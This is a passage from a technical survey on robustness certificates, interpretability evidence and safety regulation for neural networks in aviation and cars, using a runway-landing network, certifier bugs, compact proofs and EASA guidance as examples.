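Even when the formula behind a robustness guarantee is correct, a bug in the program that applies it can make the guarantee invalid. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks. They trained a digit classifier to 98.45% accuracy on MNIST without trying to make it robust. Then they repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel out, so the network's behaviour stayed essentially the same, but the small weights triggered a bug that made the certifier calculate far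 too small a Lipschitz constant.

The certifier counted 9,842 of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of them. Someone could exploit the bug by publishing a network that appears robust but is not. A second bug made the certifier approve an answer at any radius if all the scores were equal, even though the answer then had no lead.

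They also criticise power iteration, which many certifiers use to calculate a layer's constant. This method repeatedly applies the layer to a trial input, which gradually turns towards the direction that the layer stretches most. For a layer that doubles one number and leaves another unchanged, starting with equal amounts of both, the first three estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. They approach the true constant, 2, from below. The certificate divides by the constant, so stopping early makes the radius too large. For this layer alone, stopping at the first estimate would make it 26% too large.

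Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that approaches the constant from above and calculates with exact fractions. A program-checking tool proved that its code meets a formal definition of robustness. Rounding inside the network is still a problem, as it is for verifiers.

Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which trains with low-precision numbers to reduce computation. If rounding left each of 32 layers with a constant of 1.01 instead of 1, the network's constant could be as high as 1.37. In *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026) use layers whose constants can be computed exactly from a Fourier transform of the weights, but they still describe their certificates as diagnostics, not robustness guarantees.

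### Stable answers and correct ones

Out of every 100 ImageNet test images, the LipNeXt network trained for radius 0.14 classifies about 41 correctly with a certificate at that radius, 16 correctly without one, and 43 incorrectly. Some of the incorrect answers may also have certificates, because even a sound certificate does not show that an answer is right. Researchers can identify these errors because test images have labels, but an aircraft in flight has no label to check against. The certificate can therefore support a claim that sensor noise below a stated size will not change the network's output, but not a claim that the network has found the runway.

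For the landing network, that claim would be about positions instead of classes, which simplifies the calculation. If changing the image by a distance d moves a predicted corner by at most L × d pixels, and L is 10, then any change up to 0.2 moves the corner by at most two pixels. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* extends Lipschitz certificates to networks that label every pixel of an image.

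The choice of distance restricts the guarantee further. Suppose the camera moves slightly and a 100-pixel edge of the runway shifts by one pixel. If all three colour values of each pixel along that edge change by half their range, the Euclidean distance between the two images is √300 × 0.5, or 8.7. A pilot would hardly notice the difference, but this distance is much larger than any radius in the table.

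An engineer can convert a Euclidean radius into a limit on each pixel value by dividing it by the square root of the number of values. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, a radius of 1 becomes 0.0026, or two-thirds of a brightness step. Researchers have also built certificates for other distances. Brau and colleagues describe one for text classifiers that measures distance by the number of edits to the text.

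### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

Some of the limit on certified robustness is unavoidable. If two images need different answers and lie a distance D apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D. Suppose a distant runway fills 10 by 10 pixels and differs from the surrounding ground by 0.1 in each of the three colour channels. Erasing it changes the image by √300 × 0.1, or 1.73. No network can correctly report "runway" for the first image and "no runway" for the second with a certified radius above 0.87 for both, because radii that large would require it to give the same answer for both images.

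This limit probably explains little of the loss at the smaller radii in the table. It would matter at a radius of 0.14 only if two CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes were within 0.28 of each other, an average difference of about one brightness step, and photographs of different things are rarely that similar.

A small constant limits accuracy through its effect on training, not by itself. Dividing every score by 32 divides both the constant and the lead by 32, so the answers and the certified radii stay the same. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) explain in *LiST* that a network with a low constant cannot move quickly from confidence in one class to confidence in another, so it spreads its confidence over several classes. In their experiments, a network trained with a constant of 1 was much less accurate than one trained with a constant of 32. Their method adjusts the constant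 during training until the network's confidence matches how often it is right. This selects a point on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness but does not remove the trade-off.

Designs also differ in how they balance accuracy against certified robustness. Trained without artificial images, LipNeXt classifies 85.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certifies 43.3% at radius 0.42. AOL, a design from 2022, classifies only 71.6% correctly but certifies 49.0% at the same radius.

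Better methods have nevertheless raised both ordinary and certified accuracy. A 2021 design classified 74.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified 61.4% at radius 0.14. LipNeXt, using the same training data, reached 85.0% and 73.2%. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Much of the earlier loss in accuracy must therefore have come from weaker methods and smaller networks.

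More training data also helps, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the number of training images adds about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. At that rate, raising LipNeXt's certified robust accuracy at radius 0.42 from 55.8% to 90% would take about seven doublings, or 128 times as many images. Brau and colleagues doubt that adding data can keep helping indefinitely.

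## Do robustness and understanding help each other?

A certified network is more stable but less accurate. The loss of accuracy would be easier to accept if the network also became easier to interpret, because an engineer could then use it to support two claims in the assurance case. Most of the evidence on whether this happens concerns adversarial training, in which the network learns to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. This makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee stability.

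### Gradients that resemble the object

When plotted as an image, an ordinary image classifier's gradient usually looks like noise. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues reported that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers follow recognisable parts of the object, such as its edges. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) cites several later studies that found the same result.

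A simple example shows why this might happen. Suppose a classifier must tell a runway from a field using 1,001 measurements. One measures painted stripes, takes the value 1 or −1, and matches the right answer 95% of the time. The other 1,000 each measure a faint texture and average 0.1 for a runway and −0.1 for a field, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up the 1,000 texture measurements is right 99.9% of the time, because the total averages 100 for a runway and −100 for a field, with a standard deviation of only 32.

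An attacker who shifts every texture by 0.2 changes the average total from 100 to −100, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift cannot reverse the sign of the stripe measurement. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the stripes, which limits its accuracy to 95%. Its gradient has one large entry that a person can recognise instead of 1,000 small ones.

Also in 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks rely on faint patterns of this kind, which they called non-robust features. They made changes to photographs, too slight for people to see, that caused a network to misclassify them, then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. A photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a cat, for example, became a training example of a cat. A new network trained on these images learned to classify ordinary photographs correctly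 (recounted in Gorton and Lewis, 2025, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*). The invisible changes must therefore resemble patterns that real cats also have. Adversarial training discourages a network from using these patterns, so it relies more on patterns that people can see.

Srinivas and colleagues later offered another explanation. If a network's output hardly responds to changes that make a photograph unrealistic, its gradient must point mainly along changes that keep it realistic.

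In most of this work, "easier to interpret" means that a gradient, or an image that strongly activates a neuron, looks meaningful to a person. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) described the closeness of robust networks to human intuition as still unconfirmed. Visual inspection is a weak test, since some heat maps still looked meaningful after a network's weights were randomised. Even when a gradient looks clear, a person may not be able to predict the network's next answer.

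Methods meant to aid interpretation can also improve robustness. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) lists several, including penalties on large input gradients and training that smooths attributions. Gradient penalties limit how fast the output changes near the training images, so they would improve robustness whether or not anyone used the explanations.

### Does superposition cause adversarial examples?

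Superposition, in which a network stores features along overlapping directions, might explain why robustness and interpretability go together. Suppose the direction for "runway" overlaps with those of 1,000 other features by 0.05 each, some positively and some negatively. Randomly raising or lowering each of those features by 0.02 shifts the runway reading by only about 0.03, because most of the effects cancel. An attacker who chooses the sign of every change can shift it by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1, which could make an absent runway look fully present.

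Gorton and Lewis tested this idea on small networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer caused the networks to store more of them. It also made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, except around the point where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks more robust, and they stored fewer features. In these toy models, then, superposition and robustness each affected the other.

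Gorton and Lewis could vary only the robustness of ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Sparse autoencoders with a fixed number of active items reconstructed the activations more accurately when the network was more robust, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Another possible explanation is that a robust network may ignore fine detail, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap less. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active items in the last stage from 126 to 351.

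Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack exactly for a simple linear classifier. A matrix E compresses the input x, and the score of each class c is the product of its direction w_c with Ex. The small change δ that does most to move the answer from class j to class k is

δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

An attack changes each input in proportion to how far its compressed direction points from class j towards class k, even if the input is evidence for neither class. In experiments, a standard attack program found changes that closely matched this formula (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When the compressed layer had as many neurons as there were classes, the directions no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

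The formula also helps explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then placed a narrow layer before the final scores of vision transformers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict an attack's side effects on uninvolved classes. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two neurons in the narrow layer, but only 0.16 with ten. However, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that robustness to attack stayed low at every width. Widening the layer removed most of the overlap between classes, so something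 else must also make these networks vulnerable, possibly superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) asked which features adversarial training removes. The toy data had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and the adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features. This fits the account of non-robust features, but the design made the result likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and given the paper's settings, each attack was roughly five to eight times the size of a weak feature. Elimadi also tested only sparsity levels at which adversarial training was known to drop more features.

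Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They trained sparse autoencoders and calculated each item's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four items with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features, F, on simple two-class tasks, but could lower it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features, and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers gained up to four times as many.

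This doesn't refute Gorton and Lewis, who used different images and measured reconstruction error instead of counting features. Both measures also depend on sparse autoencoders, which have known faults. But if robust networks can have more features and still look clearer to people, having fewer features cannot be the whole reason for their clarity. Robust networks may have replaced obscure features with more recognisable ones, which neither measure would detect.

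### Explanations that change when the answer does not

A network can have robust outputs without having robust explanations. For example, a network can compute the larger of two inputs with one ReLU, using max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its output never changes by more than the largest change in an input. For the inputs 1.00 and 0.99, the output is 1.00 and the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Swapping the inputs leaves the output at 1.00 but also swaps the two gradient values. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero likewise moves all the credit from one input to the other. Each explanation is correct for its own pair of inputs, but the attribution jumps because (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) lie on opposite sides of x₁ = x₂, the boundary between two linear regions.

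In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this in image classifiers. Their method finds the brightest pixels in a heat map, then searches for a small change to the photograph that lowers the map's values there. The network still classifies the altered photograph correctly, but the map highlights something else. An engineer using heat maps to investigate an incident could therefore draw different conclusions from two photographs that look the same.

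Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, built a guarantee against this for class activation maps. These heat maps apply to networks whose last convolutional layer produces several small grids of numbers, one for each filter. The network averages each grid and combines the averages in a weighted sum to get the class score. The class activation map uses the same weights at each position:

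map value = w₁ × filter 1 + w₂ × filter 2 + …

CORGI first uses a verifier to bound every filter's value over all images within a chosen distance of the original. The map is a weighted sum of these values, so it can be bounded too. Suppose there are two filters, with weights 2 and −1. If the first lies between 3 and 4 at position A and the second between 0 and 1, the map there lies between 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and 2 × 4 − 0 = 8. If the map at position B lies between 1 and 4, A stays brighter than B for every allowed image. CORGI certifies the k brightest positions if the lowest lower bound among them is at least as high as the highest upper bound among the rest. It then searches for the largest distance at which this holds.

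For a "no entry" sign, CORGI guaranteed that the 15 brightest positions in the map would stay the same if no pixel changed by more than 0.0009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a quarter of one brightness step. An attack of size 0.002 displaced one of these positions, and one of size 0.07 displaced 12. For a small network with four convolutional layers, the guaranteed distances were on average a quarter to a fifth of those at which attacks succeeded. Gu and colleagues also found that the guaranteed distance was almost always smaller for the map than for the classification. An engineer who wants both guarantees must therefore accept the smaller distance, and a stable map may still be unfaithful to the network.

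*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the approach to findings about a language model's internal workings. For an early layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, its method scored 41.1% on one measure of certification at a radius of 0.0005, compared with 10.7% for interval arithmetic. At twice that radius, its score fell to 13.5%, while random sampling gave 83.1%. Sampling can miss exceptions, but the size of the gap suggests that loose bounds partly explain the low score.

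### Valid proofs that rest on the wrong features

A robustness proof can also be a source of explanations, since it must use some of the network's features to reach its conclusion. Suppose a landing classifier computes the lead of "runway" over "no runway" as

lead = 3 × car park + 1 × stripes − 2

A verifier shows that both features stay between 0.9 and 1 for every image near a particular photograph. The lead is then at least 2.7 + 0.9 − 2 = 1.6, which certifies the answer. If we delete the stripes from the formula, the lead is still at least 0.7 and the proof still works, but if we delete the car park, the lead is at most −1 and the proof fails. The classifier is therefore provably robust around this photograph because of the car park. The proof is valid because tiny changes to the pixels cannot remove a car park, but other airports may not have one, and the proof does not cover photographs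 of them.

Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, search for such dependencies automatically. They use the range that a verifier calculates for each neuron in the second-to-last layer to rank the neurons by how much each could affect the lead. They then delete low-ranked neurons as long as the verifier can still complete the proof, which leaves a few that a person can inspect. The search uses a shortcut, so the final set is small but not always the smallest possible.

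Banerjee and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, robustness proofs for ordinary networks relied on spurious input features, which have no proper connection to the class. Adversarial training removed some of these. Proofs for networks trained to be certifiable relied on none, but also left out some meaningful features. Training that combined the two approaches gave the best balance. The pattern held with different verifiers.

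This is some of the most direct evidence that robustness and sensible features go together, though people still have to judge which features are spurious. The loss of meaningful features may also be one reason certified networks are less accurate. The remaining neurons are enough for the proof, but the network may also use the deleted ones, which limits what the method can contribute to an assurance case. In the example, the proof leaves out the stripes even though they contribute to every score.

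### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

Knowing how a network works can greatly reduce the computation needed to prove how accurate it is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention layer and no feedforward layers. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists, which is few enough to run a network on all of them. This proves its exact accuracy but takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations.

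The researchers found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one. For a list containing 50 and three 49s, the 50 therefore gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the weight, and the network answers correctly.

This mechanism reduces the number of cases a proof must check. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. An even shorter proof groups together all the numbers well below the largest, because they get little attention.

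| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they handle quantities that depend on each other. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between −10 and 10. The two always add to zero, but combining the worst case of each gives −20. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the predictable part of one contribution into the other before they take the worst cases.

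The second proof saves more work as the list gets longer. There are about 10¹⁸ possible lists of ten numbers, while the work in the second proof grows only with the square of the list's length. Unlike the robustness proofs in earlier sections, these proofs cover the network's accuracy on every input, which they can do because there is a formula for the right answer.

Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the simple description. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to grade explanations. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a tighter bound or both. This test is stricter than switching off the unexplained parts of a network or setting them to their average, because a proof has to assume that those parts do as much harm as possible.

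### Bounding what an explanation leaves out

The unexplained parts also stop these proofs from scaling. In the small transformers, the product of four matrices determines the attention. Replacing this product with a simple approximation caused little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

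*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how errors accumulate in a deeper network. Its explanation is a crosscoder, a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of several layers from a single list of items. If K is the Lipschitz constant of a layer, then

error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

If each of ten layers adds a new error of 0.1, the bound reaches 102 when K is 2 and 1 when K is 1. When K is 0.5, the bound never exceeds 0.2.

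One general procedure could turn a crosscoder into a proof, so nobody would have to write a proof by hand for each network. In language models with 33 million weights, the resulting bounds were informative for single blocks of neurons but not for a whole model. Much of the difficulty comes from items that affect the same neuron. Penalising such overlaps raised the largest item's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but made the reconstruction about 20% less accurate.

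The formula suggests one way robustness could help with understanding. In a network built from layers with a constant of 1, errors in the explanation would add up instead of multiplying. The paper did not test this inference. Even if it holds, it might not be enough, because such networks also have small leads. The 1-Lipschitz classifier in the previous section had a lead of only about 0.34 on one photograph, so a total error of 1 could still hide a wrong answer.

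Greenspan and colleagues want to show that the influence of the omitted detail shrinks, as it does when K is 0.5. Their research agenda, scale-aware interpretability, uses renormalisation, a procedure from physics. A physicist removes the finest details of a system, adjusts the remaining description so that it still predicts large-scale measurements, and repeats. The physicist can safely ignore details whose influence shrinks at each step, which are called "irrelevant", but has to keep those whose influence grows.

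In physics, distance or energy usually determines which details count as fine, but neural networks have no obvious equivalent. Greenspan and colleagues suggest candidates such as the noise level in an image generator or the length of text in a language model, and they expect that the right scale may combine several of these. They do not claim that networks meet the strict conditions of the physical theory, and they have not yet derived a bound for a trained network. They say they want guarantees, or at least diagnostics that show when researchers can ignore fine detail.

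A diagnostic based on typical inputs would be easier to obtain. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates could support a claim about ordinary camera noise, but not one about adversarial examples.

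## What evidence do safety rules demand, and has interpretability supplied it?

Engineers must satisfy regulators even when they cannot bound a network's worst-case behavior. European rules and draft rules distinguish between explanations for a network's users, evidence about its inner workings for those who build and approve it, and evidence that it is robust. Interpretability research mainly concerns the inner workings, for which the requirements are least specific.

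### What the aviation regulator asks for

The most detailed guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems share tasks with them. The paper lists objectives that companies should expect to meet when they apply for approval, though EASA does not yet treat them as definitive.

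Explanations for pilots should be clear, well timed, valid, and useful for judging whether a decision is right. How much explanation a pilot needs depends on the system's role. A display that only improves what the pilot sees has to meet only the existing cockpit rules. EASA also accepts that a live explanation may not help when time is critical, and it counts what pilots learn in training as a kind of explanation given in advance. A landing aid may have to rely on that training because it leaves the pilot little time.

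When an explanation is meant for engineers, certifiers or accident investigators, the applicant has to identify who needs it, state why, and document the method. The explanation should at least clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. The suggested methods include finding the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network and drawing heat maps. Some heat-map methods did badly in the randomisation tests described in the third section. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and sets no score that an explanation must reach. It also notes that simpler models are usually easier to explain, and lets applicants choose one if it performs well enough. Rudin's proposal is much stricter, since it would rule out a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

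Several other objectives listed under "explainability" do not require anyone to look inside the network. The system should indicate a confidence level, check that its inputs lie within the operational design domain, and record data for investigators.

The robustness objectives are more concrete. The applicant must verify that the output stays stable when inputs fluctuate, for example because of sensor noise. The applicant must also test the network in snow or fog, on inputs unlike its training data, and on adversarial examples. EASA considers formal proofs promising but currently limited to "local evaluations", such as those covering inputs close to a single photograph.

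The applicant should also bound the generalisation gap, the difference between the error rate seen in development and the one to expect in operation. One formula in the concept paper is

gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

Here N is the number of training images, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d measures how many different patterns that type of network can fit. If d is one million, a million images guarantee only a gap below 0.83, which is nearly useless for an error rate. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 124 billion images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and lets applicants use a large separate test set instead. The landing study by Valentin and colleagues had 47,472 test images. With that many, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 0.6 percentage points above the measured one. This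 assumes that images in operation resemble the test images, and it still falls far short of showing one failure in a billion hours.

The concept paper provides for cases where the "AI black box" cannot be opened far enough. An applicant who only partly meets the explainability and learning objectives can add a layer of protection, such as a monitor that disables the network and hands over to a conventional backup. EASA expects systems with more authority and more critical functions to need this more often. A manufacturer could therefore, in principle, get approval for a network that nobody fully understands, but the extra layer cannot make up for a missing safety assessment.

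In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds techniques including reinforcement learning and covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, AS6983, which Christensen and colleagues still describe as forthcoming.

### Cars, medical devices and the EU AI Act

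For road vehicles, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a neural network that misses a pedestrian in a camera image. Manufacturers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component and support them with an assurance argument.

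Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, a general law in force since August 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers may have to counter. Neither article requires an account of a network's internal steps. Instructions that state what the output means, how accurate it is and where the system fails could satisfy much of Article 13.

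The Act originally set these articles to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as screening job applicants, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The deadlines therefore depend on the final text of that amendment.

The Act covers aircraft and road vehicles indirectly, through the laws of their own sectors. EASA (2026) said it had proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 to apply the Act's requirements to aviation. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to each branch of aviation.

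### Where an explanation enters an assurance case

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a template for arguing that a system is interpretable enough for its purpose. An assessor checks whether the developers chose the right interpretability method and whether they present its results in the right format, at the right time, in the right setting and to the right audience.

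A heat map for the landing aid could be adequate for an accident investigator but not for a pilot. The investigator has weeks to compare hundreds of maps with edited photographs, while a pilot who sees a map on a cockpit display has seconds to act and no way of checking it. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward adds that projects need interpretability for different reasons. One may have to explain an accident afterwards, while another cannot tolerate an accident and needs to predict the system's behaviour in advance.

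For a neural network, the claim about the right method is the hardest to support. Perfect format and timing make an unfaithful explanation more convincing without making it faithful. The pattern supports a claim about interpretability, but the engineer must still show how interpretability makes the aircraft safer. The safety case by Zhao and colleagues includes interpretability as a goal but gives no argument that the goal is met, and relies almost entirely on arguments about reliability.

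Interpretability could contribute to the evidence safety rules demand by supporting the initial belief in a system that engineers need before testing begins, as the first section explained. Evidence that the landing network finds corners from the runway itself, rather than from features that happen to surround it, would help justify that belief. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, include such mechanistic evidence among seven families of evidence, alongside formal methods and data from operation.

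The interpretability tool then also needs some assurance. EASA proposes that when an organisation relies on an AI tool's output without independently verifying it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A learned dictionary of features used as safety evidence seems to be such a tool.

### Looking inside the landing network

Valentin and colleagues tried to produce this kind of evidence in May 2026. They deliberately made the last step of their network simple. For each runway corner, this step scores each of the image's 256 patches with a weighted sum of the patch's 384 numbers. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, then uses those shares to average the patches' positions. The step has only about 1,500 weights, too few to do much computation, so the useful information must already be in the patches' numbers.

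The researchers used dictionary learning to rewrite each patch as a combination of at most 8 out of 512 learned items. On a held-out sample, the combinations reproduced more than 90% of the variation in those numbers. The researchers drew the sample disproportionately from the patches that most influence the answer, because background patches would otherwise have outnumbered them by nearly a hundred to one.

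Next, they sorted the items by using the fact that the images came from four sources, two simulators and two collections of satellite imagery. An item that detects threshold stripes should be active about equally often in all four, while an item that detects one simulator's textures should not. They measured this with

variation = standard deviation of the four activation rates / mean of the four rates

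An item active on 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% of patches has a variation of 0.07, while one active on 38%, 1%, 1% and 0% has a variation of 1.62. Valentin and colleagues called the half of the items with lower variation "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". In their slightly curated examples, contentful items respond to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines.

They then estimated how much the last step relies on each item:

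reliance = strength of the item's effect on the last step × average activation of the item

Contentful items received 81.7% of the total. The researchers take this as a sign that the network relies mostly on the structure of the scene.

They also built a monitor that decides whether to trust the network on a given image. It records which items are active and calculates

trust = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + …)

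Each a is 1 if an item is active and 0 if not, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The constant b cannot be positive and no β can be negative, so an image is untrusted by default and each active item can only raise its score. Training reduced most of the β values to zero, leaving about 34 items. The monitor distinguished images with a runway from images without one with an AUROC (the AUC of the fourth section) of 0.96. About 78% of the items it used were contentful, compared with 50% expected from a random choice.

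### How much the landing study shows

Splitting the items at the median labels half of them contentful whatever the network has learned, so a network that had learned only rendering styles would still have 256 "contentful" items.

The 82% figure also need not mean that the last step prefers stable features, because reliance depends on how often an item is active. Suppose that every contentful item is active on 8% of patches from all four sources, and every stylistic item on 8% of patches from one source and none from the others. If each source supplies equally many patches, the stylistic items are active a quarter as often on average. A last step that was equally sensitive to all 512 items would then put 80% of its reliance on the contentful ones. Real items will not follow this pattern exactly. Reporting the strength of each item's effect separately from its activation would help settle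 whether the last step prefers stable features.

The score also failed to distinguish a better network from a worse one. Valentin and colleagues trained a second network from random weights rather than from a network already trained on other images. Its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first network. Yet 79.8% of its reliance was on contentful items, and the difference from the first network's share was well within the variation between training runs. They acknowledge that the score cannot explain the gap in accuracy.

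Stability across sources can show whether an item responds to the scene or to a program's drawing style, but not whether it responds to a relevant part of the scene. A car park beside the runway might appear in all four sources, and an item that detected it would count as contentful. The researchers warn that if all four sources share a quirk such as clear skies, items that respond to it would be misclassified. They have not yet switched items off to see whether the corners move, which would test more directly what the network uses.

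The monitor's task was fairly easy. It had to reject crops with all four runway corners out of view, for which no correct answer was possible. This is a realistic failure if an earlier program crops the wrong part of the photograph. But the study does not test whether the monitor detects the more worrying images, in which the runway is in view and the network still misplaces its corners. Even on the easy task, an AUROC of 0.96 leaves many errors. If the monitor's scores for good and bad images followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 1% of good images would catch only about 56% of bad ones.

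The study is also only loosely linked to the regulator's objectives. Valentin and colleagues present their method as a way to monitor the network's "situation representation", which EASA's concept paper uses for the machine counterpart of a pilot's situational awareness in systems that collaborate with people. The term covers the state of the aircraft, its surroundings and the pilot, and the concept paper does not connect it to a network's activations. The study fits better under the objectives for documenting explanation methods.

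Even so, the study gives an assessor something to inspect and challenge, which a test score does not. The researchers also list what certification would still require, including specifying which items should be contentful, analyzing what the dictionary misses, and checking that the items survive retraining.

### Correct advice without an explanation

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center took the opposite approach with Safety Nets, which guarantee correct answers at chosen points without anyone having to understand the network. An optimisation program first works out the best collision-avoidance advice at every point on a grid, and small neural networks store that advice compactly. The engineers then check the networks at every grid point and put any corrections in a lookup table. In flight, the system checks the table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

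They built one system for horizontal turns and another for climbs and descents, both based on simplified public versions of the real software. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated space needed to store one byte of advice for every grid point without a network.

| System | Networks | Grid points | Network correct | Corrections stored | Size of Safety Net | One byte per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
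| Horizontal | 40 | 2.2 million | 99.65% | about 7,500 | 4.8 MiB | 2.1 MiB |
| Vertical | 9 | 36.5 million | 97.77% | about 814,000 | 222.8 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The generalisation gap is zero at the grid points because the engineers have checked every case. Even the worst network they trained could satisfy the same objectives with a larger table. For this kind of problem, exhaustive checking provides much stronger evidence than any current explanation could.

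The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the table for the full collision-avoidance software, which needs at least 4 GiB. But their simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft at one speed, and both systems keep only the best advice for each point instead of a score for every option. As the last column shows, a plain list of that advice would take less space than either Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better packing would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. They also estimate that the full problem has about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the horizontal system. A network might save more there, but they caution that their sizes do not predict those of a production version.

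The guarantee holds only at the grid points, and in flight the system rounds each encounter to the nearest one. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, so rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At the maximum range of 17 kilometres, a shift of that size misplaces the other aircraft by about 1.3 kilometres. An earlier Safety Net by other researchers used verification to prove agreement throughout the boxes between grid points, but only for a restricted set of encounters. Neither version shows that the original table prevents collisions.

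Interpretation might have helped explain the networks' errors. In the comparison of designs, horizontal networks typically made more errors than vertical ones. Christensen and colleagues suggest that this is because angles wrap around, but they did not test this by replacing each angle with its sine and cosine. Each vertical network also had about 75 times as many training points, which could explain the difference. In the final systems, where the engineers kept the best of five training runs, the horizontal networks made fewer errors than the vertical ones. The wrap-around explanation therefore remains a guess, though the guarantee does not depend on it.

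### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

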